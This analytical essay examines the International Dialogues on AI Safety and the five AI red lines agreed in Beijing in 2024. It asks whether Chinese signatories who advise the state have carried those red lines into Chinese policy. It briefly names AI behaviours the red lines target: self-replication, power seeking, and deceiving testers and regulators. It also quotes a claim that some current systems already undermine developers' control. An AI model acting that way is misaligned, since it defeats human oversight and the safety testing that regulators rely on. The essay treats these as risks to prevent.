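# Chinese scientists who advise the state and the AI red lines of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

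## The dialogues and the red lines they proposed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of unofficial meetings at which senior computer scientists and governance experts from China and the West write joint statements about the gravest risks of artificial intelligence. The series began in October 2023 and reached its fifth meeting in April 2026. It is best known for the five red lines proposed at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, which are limits on what any AI system should ever do or be able to do.

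Several of the Chinese signatories also advise the Chinese state, some formally and some informally. Participants with some standing with the state include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Can people who sign a statement with foreign colleagues and also advise their own government turn that statement into policy?

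That question involves three claims that people often confuse: that the advisers influence the state, that the dialogues influence what the advisers write, and that the red lines have become state policy. The third does not follow from the other two, because an adviser can influence a minister on subjects other than the red lines.

### Founders, organisers and Track II

Yao and Zhang founded the series with two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, also a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The four convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded at Tsinghua, the meeting ran from 18 to 20 October 2023, and more than twenty people came but only some signed the statement. It was published on 31 October, just before governments gathered for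 the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. The timing seems to have been deliberate, since CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the press release from Russell's research centre, lists the wish to "inform intergovernmental processes" among the meeting's aims.

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, runs the series. It started as a project of FAR.AI, a research group in Berkeley, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Each meeting also has local partners. In China these were the Beijing Academy of AI in 2024 and, in 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao.

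The dialogues are a form of Track II diplomacy, in which unofficial experts from different countries talk and some of them report to their governments afterwards. Track I is official negotiation between governments. Much of the attraction of Track II is that nobody present can bind a state, so a government can hear an idea without having to endorse or reject it. Heide knew the method before he ran the series. He co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which was published on the day the Oxford statement appeared and gives organisers of such meetings advice drawn partly from the literature on Track II diplomacy.

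In practice, the line between official and unofficial is blurry. The lists of signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include the head of Singapore's AI safety institute (Beijing and Venice statements) and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that works on China's AI standards (Shanghai statement). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, names the Ditchley and Beijing statements as examples of Track II texts that have informed later official negotiations. Even if that is right, it concerns talks between governments and doesn't show what happened to the texts inside China.

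### What each meeting asked for

At Oxford, the signatories called for mandatory registration of AI models above a certain capability level, independent audits of the leading developers, and "clear red lines" that, if crossed, would require the operator to immediately shut down a system and all its copies. They did not name any specific red lines. Participants at the Beijing dialogue listed them five months later, and participants at the Venice dialogue in September 2024 worked out how to police them.

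The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about deception by AI systems. Earlier statements had treated the danger as largely a future one, but in Shanghai the scientists wrote that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their developers' attempts to control them. They asked developers for safety assurance and called for research into systems that are safe by design. They also asked for red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate the verification.

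The statement from the London dialogue, held from 17 to 19 April 2026, shifted the focus to people who misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR reprinted the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected non-state actors "with minimal capacity" to acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to write these into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. They gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. The text mentions loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, only once, near the end. It never uses the phrase "red line", so tracing the London meeting's influence on Chinese documents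 would require searching for other terms.

Translation causes a similar difficulty. The English versions of the Oxford and Venice statements both describe AI safety as a "global public good". The Chinese version of the Oxford statement uses 全球的共同利益, roughly "a common interest of the whole world", while the Chinese version of the Venice statement uses the economist's term, 全球公共产品. If 全球公共产品 appears in an official text, the Oxford statement is unlikely to be the source.

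### The five red lines

Twenty-four people signed the Beijing statement. The list in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) runs as follows.

- Replication and self-improvement: a system must not be capable of copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability.
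- Power seeking: a system must not act "to unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapons: a system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, and it must not breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: a system must not be capable of carrying out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
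- Deception: a system must not be capable of consistently misleading the people who design or regulate it about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The red line on deception protects the others, because regulators test a model to learn whether it can copy itself or help design a pathogen, and a model that could reliably mislead its testers would make the results worthless. The other red lines leave a lot to judgement, with words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". The signatories described the list as non-exhaustive and intended to add to it at later meetings. The document's Chinese title translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus" and does not contain the term "red line", according to *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

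The signatories also proposed a plan for enforcing the red lines. Governments would immediately begin registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that they would know which advanced systems exist within their borders and could stop a dangerous one from spreading. National regulators would adopt matching requirements.

Under this scheme, an international audit would judge whether a country's regulations meet the common standard, and the country's access to global markets would depend on the result. This seems to mean that a developer in a country with lax rules could not sell abroad, however careful that developer was. The signatories did not specify who would carry out the audit and asked only, in general terms, for multilateral institutions with powers of enforcement.

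Developers would carry the burden of proof and would have to show convincingly, by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that a system will not cross the lines. This would keep a model that nobody understands off the market, whereas a rule requiring regulators to demonstrate danger before stopping a release would let it go on sale. The signatories acknowledged that the tools for such a demonstration were not ready and asked researchers to develop them before there was any real risk of a crossing.

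They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed this request, but at a roundtable published later the same month he argued for at least 10 or 15 per cent. Concordia AI noted that Zhang Ya-Qin's own public proposal also fell short of a third. Signatories may ask for less individually than they endorse as a group. Signing also did not oblige anyone to act. The head of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance both signed without committing their companies to any concrete measure.

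### What Venice added

The Beijing plan gave regulators no way to tell that a model was approaching a red line before it crossed it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) addresses this with early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come near to crossing it. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing. Above it, the model faces stricter checks and the developer has to submit a safety case, which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Makers of other safety-critical machinery already submit safety cases. The state could require that independent experts approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it.

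Checks would continue after release. The signatories suggested, for instance, software that tests whether the safety case's assumptions still hold and safely shuts the model down if someone runs it outside the conditions those assumptions cover. External auditors would get enough access to the company's staff, systems and records to verify its claims.

The scientists also proposed an international body to bring together each country's AI safety authorities. It would ensure that every state adopts minimum precautions: model registration, disclosure, and tripwires, which are agreed warning signs that set off a response. Later it could set verification standards, again with market access as the incentive to comply. This design is more modest than a world regulator because the national authorities do the work, but it assumes that each country has one. China's nearest counterpart to the British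 and American safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared only in February 2025, and it is a network of institutions without regulatory powers.

Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, were three of the best-connected Chinese participants. They joined the Venice discussion remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024).

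### Who decides in China

None of these people can make Chinese policy. Power lies with the Communist Party, whose general secretary, Xi Jinping, heads the Politburo, a group of about two dozen top officials, and its smaller Standing Committee, which decides the largest questions. The State Council, the cabinet led by Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking party leader, turns party priorities into plans and regulations. Under it, the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates abroad, and the National Development and Reform Commission does the economic planning. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is both a party office and a state regulator, has led the writing of binding rules for AI services open to the public. The National People's Congress passes laws, often from State Council drafts. Outside experts have no vote as advisers at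 any of these levels, but they offer drafts and opinions and occasionally brief top leaders. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI. His name is on none of the first four IDAIS statements.

### The second day in Beijing

The signatories spent 10 March 2024 in discussion and agreed on a statement setting out their red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) by FAR.AI, which then ran the Safe AI Forum as a project. The next day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI firm 01.ai, and discussed existential risk with them. FAR.AI reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement".

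A second, less detailed account comes from the Financial Times. Its article *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* reports that Chinese government officials were at the meeting and interprets their presence as "a signal of tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". This supports the claim that officials came, but the endorsement is the reporters' inference, and the article does not mention enthusiasm. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, describing "remarkable agreement" on AI safety and the red lines, but he was talking about the forum as a whole.

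Neither FAR.AI nor the Financial Times names an official, a rank or a ministry, and "senior official" can mean a vice minister or the head of a bureau, who have very different levels of influence. A host can also speak warmly to distinguished guests without committing to anything. The organisers' account is imprecise in at least one place. It lists Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, among those who attended, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes his trip to Shanghai sixteen months later as apparently his first to China. Presumably he joined remotely or only signed.

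The Shanghai meeting of 2025 is better documented. The organisers again reported that the scientists had presented their statement to senior officials, without naming the officials. But Concordia AI identifies two officials whom Hinton met around the same time, in talks separate from the dialogue. He met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, together with Yao, and he also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so its account is not independent, but there are official summaries of both conversations. They contain general remarks about balancing development with safety and do not disclose which risks came up. Yao's access to a member of the Politburo is therefore documented, but there is no record that red lines were discussed.

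Zhang Ya-Qin made a much stronger claim after Venice. FAR.AI's announcement of the meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), quotes him as saying that the results and statements of IDAIS had served as "a critical and credible source of references for many governments" in making policy and regulation, "including China". Zhang is well placed to know, but as a founder he also has an interest in saying so. He did not name a document. If he is right, some official text should contain a phrase, threshold or definition that also appears in one of the statements and did not circulate in China before that statement.

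## What standing each participant has with the Chinese state

Officials can read IDAIS statements online, but a phrase from one is more likely to enter an official text if someone they already listen to brings it to them. Some Chinese participants are better placed to do that than others. Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Andrew Yao can all fairly be called advisers, but their positions have little in common. Xue chairs an expert committee that advises a ministry, Fu is a former vice minister, and Yao has received a public letter from Xi Jinping.

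### Four kinds of standing

A formal advisory seat is a named post on a body set up to advise the state. A former official knows how the government produces its documents and whom to call. Scientific prestige gives a person standing when leaders acknowledge it in public, which they do for few scientists, even eminent ones. Occasional consultation means that a leader or a ministry asks an expert about one document or one problem, and the relationship may end there.

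These kinds of standing differ most in whether they let someone raise a subject. A committee chair can put AI risk on the agenda, and a former vice minister can mention it to an old colleague, but an expert brought in for a single consultation mostly answers the official's question. Advisory seats also leave evidence such as membership lists and certificates, while a conversation between old colleagues leaves nothing that an outsider could find. Anyone who works from public evidence will therefore tend to overrate people with formal titles relative to people with personal ties to officials.

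Sheehan argues in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that academics have a stronger voice in Chinese policy than in American policy. Technology executives dominate the American debate about AI, but Chinese executives are less eager and less able to dominate theirs, and professors fill most of the Chinese government's advisory bodies. Academics' closeness to the state also limits their independence. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, point out that Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, who keep research in line with national goals.

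### Seats on state bodies

Xue has the best-documented formal position. Singer and colleagues call him an important external adviser to the State Council. His exact title is counsellor of the State Council (国务院参事), according to *薛 澜* (2022), his biography on the website of the Tsinghua University college he heads. Caixin's *Xue Lan 薛澜*, a speaker biography for a 2024 forum, gives the same title. Counsellors receive their certificates from the premier. The State Council's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020) reports that Li Keqiang, then premier, gave certificates to eleven new counsellors in August 2020. Xue was not among them, so he joined in another year, no later than October 2022. Biographies are weaker evidence than a notice of appointment, but a state university is unlikely to invent a State Council title for one of its deans.

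Xue also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. The 2022 biography lists this post, and Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) still listed it in July 2026. In September 2021 the committee issued the "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence", and one of the six norms was to keep AI always under human control. Sheehan regards this as the first hint that concerns about the most advanced AI systems were entering Chinese policy.

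He also calls the norms "soft law" from a single ministry. The Cyberspace Administration issued the following year's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which dealt with online content. So Xue's committee advises a ministry that issues guidance, while a different body writes the binding rules. The norms may be evidence of Xue's influence on the state, but they predate the first dialogue by two years, so they can't be evidence that IDAIS influenced him.

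Li Keqiang also consulted Xue at least once, in January 2014, when he invited experts and business people to Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report. Tsinghua University's *Premier LI Keqiang Consulted with Dean XUE Lan on Government Work* (2014) reports that Xue proposed stronger social regulation, better market conditions for innovation, and pay reform in education and medicine. His access to top leaders thus began well before AI risk was a political subject, and probably doesn't depend on it. But Li Keqiang left office in 2023, and it isn't known whether his successor, Li Qiang, values the same people.

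Tsinghua University's undated biography *XUE Lan* also lists him as a member of a National Committee for Strategic Consultation and Comprehensive Review. Xue belongs to a United Nations committee on public administration too, but this is weaker evidence of his standing with the Chinese state. The UN Secretary-General nominated him and 23 others, and he serves in a personal capacity, according to Tsinghua's *Xue Lan has been reappointed as a member of the UN Committee*.

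Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on the committee that Xue chairs. He is better known abroad than most of his colleagues, having served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and told the UN Security Council that advanced AI might lead to human extinction. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which seems to test Chinese models. Singer and colleagues compare it to an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing. Unlike Xue, who studies public policy, Zeng builds AI systems modelled on the brain, so the committee has a technical researcher who shares the dialogues' worries.

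### A former vice minister

Fu Ying is a diplomat, so the phrase "Chinese scientists" misdescribes what she brings to the dialogues. As a vice minister, she was one of the highest-ranking women in the history of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security for years. According to Singer and colleagues, by 2019 she had led work on a set of AI principles, including that AI should be controllable and *anquan*, a Chinese word that means both "safe" and "secure".

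Her value to the other signatories probably lies in knowing what Chinese negotiators can accept and how to put it to them. There is no public record of how often she still speaks to serving officials, and such contacts weaken as former colleagues retire. Her role also tends to be informal. She published a newspaper article about the launch of CnAISDA, the Chinese network of AI safety institutions, but the network's website does not mention her. IDAIS prints her name without a title or institution under each statement she signed, although it gives most signatories several lines of posts. A few Western signatories are also listed by name alone, so the omission may only mean that they signed as private individuals.

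### Prestige without a known seat

Yao's standing comes from his science. He was born in China, spent thirty years at leading American universities, and returned in 2004 as a dean at Tsinghua, where he set up the Yao Class, an extremely selective undergraduate programme. Its graduates have founded some of China's leading AI companies. Sheehan calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in the country and believes policymakers take his views seriously.

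In June 2024, three months after the Beijing dialogue, the Chinese government published a letter from Xi to Yao. The title describes it as a reply, so a letter from Yao had evidently reached Xi. That is more access than most signatories can show, but one published reply doesn't establish a regular correspondence. Singer and colleagues describe Xi's letter as praise for Yao's scientific work and mention nothing in it about AI safety. They also name government committees in their profiles of Xue and Zeng but none in their profile of Yao. He may still sit on one, though they would have had good reason to mention an important one.

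Zhang Ya-Qin's standing is harder to determine. A news item from Tsinghua AIR, the institute he founded, describes him as its founding dean, a chair professor, and a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, an honour for scientists who are not Chinese citizens. Before that he was president of Baidu. None of these posts is a government advisory seat or a past government office, and other academicians, not political leaders, elect the academy's members. The institute's description may be incomplete. Zhang made the boldest claim about the dialogues, that China's government has used their statements in making policy, but on this evidence his own ties to that government are the least documented among the dialogues' founders.

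Yao and Zhang both served as senior advisers to the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio led. This formal role in AI safety was for the British government, which commissioned the report, rather than the Chinese government.

Xue, Fu, Yao and Zhang all work at Tsinghua, and Xue sits on the academic committee of Fu's centre. An official who hears the same warning from all four might take it for a broad consensus among Chinese experts, when it could be the shared view of a few colleagues.

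### Who signed and who only came

The record of signatures matters because someone who attends a meeting without signing has not endorsed anything. The table covers the first four dialogues.

| Person | Documented standing with the state | Statements signed, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Formal seats; consultation with the premier in 2014 | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Formal seat | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
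| Fu Ying | Past office | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Andrew Yao | Scientific prestige, acknowledged by Xi | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | None of the four kinds clearly | Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai; records conflict on Venice |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of a state-affiliated laboratory | None; came to Shanghai |
| Gao Wen | Formal seats; lecture to the Politburo | None |

Yao and Zhang also signed the London statement of April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Yao has therefore signed all five statements.

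It is unclear whether Zhang has also signed, because the organisers' records of the Venice meeting conflict. IDAIS names him among the scientists who convened there but not among the signatories under the statement, while another list from the organisers marks him as having signed. He publicly praised the results afterwards, so the omission may well be a clerical error.

It is more puzzling that Zhou Bowen did not sign the statement from the July 2025 dialogue. He directs the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the dialogue, and IDAIS lists him among the prominent people who attended. Two of his researchers signed. Sheehan reports that at a conference in Shanghai a year earlier, Zhou and Yao had both called for an urgent shift of AI research towards safety. There can't be a general rule against the heads of state-backed laboratories signing, because the chairman and the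 director of the Beijing Academy of AI, which the government also backs, both signed the red lines in 2024. But perhaps the head of such a laboratory has to be more careful than his staff about what he signs with foreigners.

### What they have said in public

Yao has given the starkest warnings. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's most prominent annual AI event, that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. He was speaking to a large Chinese audience only weeks after Xi had honoured him with a letter, which suggests that human extinction is not a taboo subject for someone in his position.

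He was milder in an interview at the Shanghai conference, reported in Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He said safety work is more important for AI because it lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. He added that people everywhere can enjoy a better life if safety governance works well, and that Shanghai is a good place to advance it.

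Xue has warned about AI risks in both the United States and China. On 30 April 2026 he spoke at a meeting on existential risks from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) publicised the event on the website of Xue's institute. Three months later he gave an interview to the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, and the newsletter Pekingnology translated the interview. He sorted the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control, and effects on society as a whole, and said that loss of control was the most concerning and had already begun to emerge. He ended by describing a model that keeps improving itself with no human engineers involved, which he called "a stage that must be avoided."

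This comes close to the Beijing red line against self-improvement without human approval, but Xue mentioned neither the dialogues nor red lines in the interview. He also praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and said that no other country guides AI development as actively as China. Readers of the *People's Daily* would have taken his warning as an argument for what the party was already doing. Xue may see it that way himself, or this may be the only way to publish such a warning there.

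The advisers probably did not get these worries from the dialogues, the first of which met in October 2023. Fu's principles date from 2019, Yao began to raise safety in talks around 2020, and Xue's committee asked for human control in 2021. Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and Zhang spoke publicly about AI safety in the first half of that year. Because the participants were already concerned, evidence that the dialogues affected their later writing has to be more specific than concern, such as a definition, a threshold or a turn of phrase.

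Even specific proposals can have another origin. Also in October 2023, Yao and Xue published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In it, they asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the same share demanded in the Beijing statement five months later. If a Chinese ministry adopted that figure, the paper would be as plausible a source as the statement.

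MIRI is an American research institute that works on the dangers of superhuman AI. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) says that Xue, Zeng and Yao are among the leaders of CnAISDA and have all expressed concern about the deadly potential of such AI. This is good evidence of the three men's views, but it is evidence of the Chinese government's views only to the extent that the government chose them because of those concerns or listens to them about those concerns.

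### Whom the state picked

Another way to judge a scientist's standing is by whom the state picks when it could have almost anyone. The Politburo regularly holds study sessions where an expert lectures on one subject. For AI, it chose Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in April 2025. When Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who had earlier researched AI at a leading Chinese university. None of the three had signed an IDAIS statement when they were chosen, and none signed any of the first four.

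None of the three people chosen had signed a statement from the dialogues, but only the choice of Zheng could indicate whether the state prefers or avoids signatories. In 2018 the dialogues did not exist, so the Politburo had no signatories to consider. Wu went to Bletchley as a serving official, and the Oxford statement had come out only a day before the summit opened. By April 2025, when the Politburo picked Zheng, three statements were public and dozens of people had signed them. We can't tell from one case whether the Politburo wanted to avoid people who sign appeals with foreigners, whether it wanted a senior engineer who had run a university, or whether Zheng was the choice of an official who knew him.

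The state has relied on signatories for other tasks. Xue has continued to chair the governance committee since signing the red lines, and the *People's Daily* still interviews him. Yao joined Hinton's meeting with Chen Jining, the Politburo member who runs Shanghai. According to Singer and colleagues, the leaders of CnAISDA credibly claim government backing for a network whose main job is to represent China abroad. Guest, one of the three authors, had earlier written with Fynn Heide, who runs IDAIS, about AI safety dialogues, so the three are not complete outsiders to this circle. Still, in the public record, signatories help write guidance and speak to foreigners, while the two experts who lectured the Politburo on AI were not signatories.

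Gao complicates this pattern because he has much the same fears as the signatories. He heads a large AI laboratory, is a dean at Peking University, and sits on several high-level bodies that advise the government on science and technology. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He and his co-authors warned that such a system might repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities, and that without sufficient countermeasures the outcome would "inevitably be catastrophic". Gao is less worried than Yao about how soon this might happen. According to Sheehan, he described such systems as a distant possibility at the Shanghai conference in July 2024.

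Gao's paper appeared three years before the signatories in Beijing set their red line against unapproved self-improvement. If the same fear appears in an official text, Gao, who signed none of the first four statements, could have introduced it through the bodies he sits on.

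## What a red line is, in the statement and in Chinese policy

To trace the dialogues' influence on Chinese official texts, a reader needs to know what counts as a red line and what Chinese officials usually mean by the term. A text can express the same fears as the Beijing statement without setting a red line, and it can use the words "red line" without being influenced by the dialogues.

### Red lines, thresholds, principles and levels

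Definitions of a red line differ on what a crossing means. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, told the 25 researchers they interviewed that it is a limit whose crossing "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". This definition assumes that the line may be crossed one day. The 76 experts behind The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) instead looked for risks that "should never be permitted", which makes a red line a ban and means that a crossing is a failure of the ban.

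The dialogues have used both ideas. The Oxford signatories wanted operators to be required to shut down a system that crossed a red line. The Beijing signatories planned almost entirely for prevention, so their red lines are limits that nobody may ever let a system cross.

The early-warning thresholds proposed in Venice come some way before that limit. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, had already distinguished the two in a speech at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. He asked governments to agree on red lines, test continuously for signs that a model is approaching one, and prepare responses for when a model passes a threshold. These could include compulsory safety research or closer human oversight until someone has shown that the model is safe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly distinguishes thresholds that should halt development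 from those that should only trigger more risk management.

A general principle sets a goal without defining what would violate it. The best-known Chinese example is that AI must always remain under human control. Xue Lan's committee adopted this principle in 2021, and Sheehan points out that Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it in October 2023. Graded risk levels sort systems into classes and impose heavier duties on the more dangerous ones.

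The Beijing statement's red line on cyberattacks shows how much the choice of form matters. In the table, the red line's wording follows the statement, and the other wordings are invented for comparison.

| Form | Rule on cyberattacks | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | No AI system may be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. | It may not build or release such a system. |
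| Early-warning threshold | A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network without human help is close to the red line. | It must pass stricter tests and submit a safety case before it continues. |
| General principle | People must keep control of any AI system that can affect computer networks. | Nothing definite, until a regulator says what control requires. |
| Graded risk level | Models fall into four levels, from explaining known software flaws to running a whole attack alone. | Its duties grow with the level, and the top level may still be legal. |

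Almost any developer could accept the general principle without changing its practices. Graded levels constrain developers more, but they can allow a dangerous model under strict conditions, whereas a red line prohibits it. Governments may therefore find levels easier to agree on, and a 2026 Chinese proposal would use response levels instead of red lines.

### Red lines for land

Chinese officials used the term *hongxian* (红线), or red line, long before anyone applied it to AI. The best-known example is the rule that the country must keep 120 million hectares (1.8 billion mu in Chinese units) of farmland for agriculture alone. The Ministry of Natural Resources insists that nobody may breach this minimum (China Daily, 2025). China had nearly 1.94 billion mu at the end of 2024 (Xinhua, 2025), about 8 per cent more than required.

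The farmland red line applies to officials as well as builders. China Daily's *Responsibility for farmland protection* (2018) describes a State Council document that made provincial governments and their officials responsible for protecting farmland, with targets for each province and a system of evaluation. China Daily's *China adopts new law to protect farmland* (2026) reports that the state has since tightened the rules. Officials who leave a post now face a review of how well they protected farmland there, and the authorities are to use satellites to monitor the land.

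Ecological red lines are boundaries on a map, which provincial governments issue with the State Council's approval. China began to pilot them in 2000, two years after catastrophic floods on the Yangtze, according to Dialogue Earth's *How to strengthen China's ecological redlines*. Most construction inside them is illegal, but China Daily lists exceptions such as patrols, scientific research and disaster prevention. A province must get the State Council's approval again to move a boundary, and the authorities fine or otherwise punish breaches, according to Science and Technology Daily (2022). China Daily reported that in 2025 the party and the State Council also set penalties for local leaders who neglect their environmental duties more generally.

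Enforcement is weaker than these rules suggest. Local officials often overlook ecological red lines when someone wants to build a railway, road or pipeline, according to an article in Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site. Such projects made up 80 per cent of the breaches that one environmental group had documented since 2018. The group's data also suggested that provinces or lower authorities had reviewed over three quarters of the potentially invasive projects without sending them to the State Council. The region of Guangxi drew its first ecological red line in 2018 but never published its location, so outsiders could only estimate whether a project that damaged mangroves was inside it. *Rules to balance farmland protections, food security* (Li Menghan, 2025) describes measures that allow "necessary adjustments" even to the best-protected farmland and give local authorities some autonomy, provided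 that the national total stays above a minimum.

So a Chinese official who hears "red line" may think of a serious commitment with a measurable limit, a responsible office and a penalty, but also of something that the central government can adjust and local governments sometimes ignore. The Beijing signatories asked governments to build enforcement mechanisms, but their red lines set no numerical limits and name no responsible office. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds the same weakness in AI companies' published thresholds. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently.

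Breaches of a farmland red line are also easier to detect and reverse. Farmland disappears plot by plot, satellites can record the loss, and the state can order someone to restore a field. If a model copies itself onto computers that nobody knows about, there may be no way to undo that. A farmland red line can still work with exceptions and late corrections that would make an AI red line nearly useless.

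### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* also makes Chinese AI policy harder to interpret. It can mean safety from accidents or security against attack, and in China the idea of security extends to political content. The Cyberspace Administration's early AI rules required companies to evaluate their algorithms for *anquan*. Sheehan explains that the purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' rights, though an English reader might expect a test for dangerous behaviour.

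"Controllable" has a similar problem. For years senior leaders called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan thinks the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. A scientist worried about loss of control could read the same words as a demand that people be able to stop an AI system.

In July 2024 the party's leadership called for an oversight system for AI *anquan* in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. A signatory of the red lines could take this as a call to test models for loss of control, a censor could take it as a call to check chatbots' output, and an intelligence officer could think of foreign spies. Sheehan tries to infer the meaning from the clause's position. It comes in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while AI-generated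 content has its own section. This is a good argument against the censor's reading but a weaker one against the intelligence officer's, because the clause directly follows one on cybersecurity and the whole passage belongs to a part on national security. An official explainer did not settle the meaning either, since it mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

This ambiguity may help the advisers, because officials with different worries can approve the same sentence. But it also makes *anquan* poor evidence that an idea from the dialogues reached an official text. It would be better evidence only if the surrounding text named a danger, such as a model that escapes human control.

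### Li Qiang at Davos

Premier Li Qiang spoke of a red line for AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January 2024, almost eight weeks before the Beijing statement. The forum's transcript of his prepared address, Li (2024), *Davos 2024*, does not mention a red line, and mentions AI only as one of several technologies that China is applying faster. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, he made the remark afterwards, in a long answer to a question about China's role in global AI governance. The Pakistani newspaper *Business Recorder* attributed it to a speech, but that is probably loose wording.

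Li said that humans must control machines and that AI development needs "a red line that must not be crossed". In the newspaper's version, he based this red line on the demand that AI should serve human progress, and added that AI should benefit most of humanity and not a small group. Neither that version nor Caixin Global's *China premier says humans must control machines in AI development* (2024) reports any particular act or ability that he wanted to forbid. His red line was closer to a general principle, and Concordia AI noted that he had announced no new policy.

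The premier could have taken the phrase from the dialogues, since the Oxford signatories had asked for "clear red lines" eleven weeks earlier, as CHAI reported. But his government also protects farmland with red lines, so he hardly needed foreign scientists to suggest the term. The Beijing signatories may even have taken the phrase from the premier, who had just used it in public, though this is only a guess. The words "red line" in a later Chinese document therefore don't prove that the dialogues influenced it. A list of forbidden abilities resembling the one from Beijing would be much better evidence.

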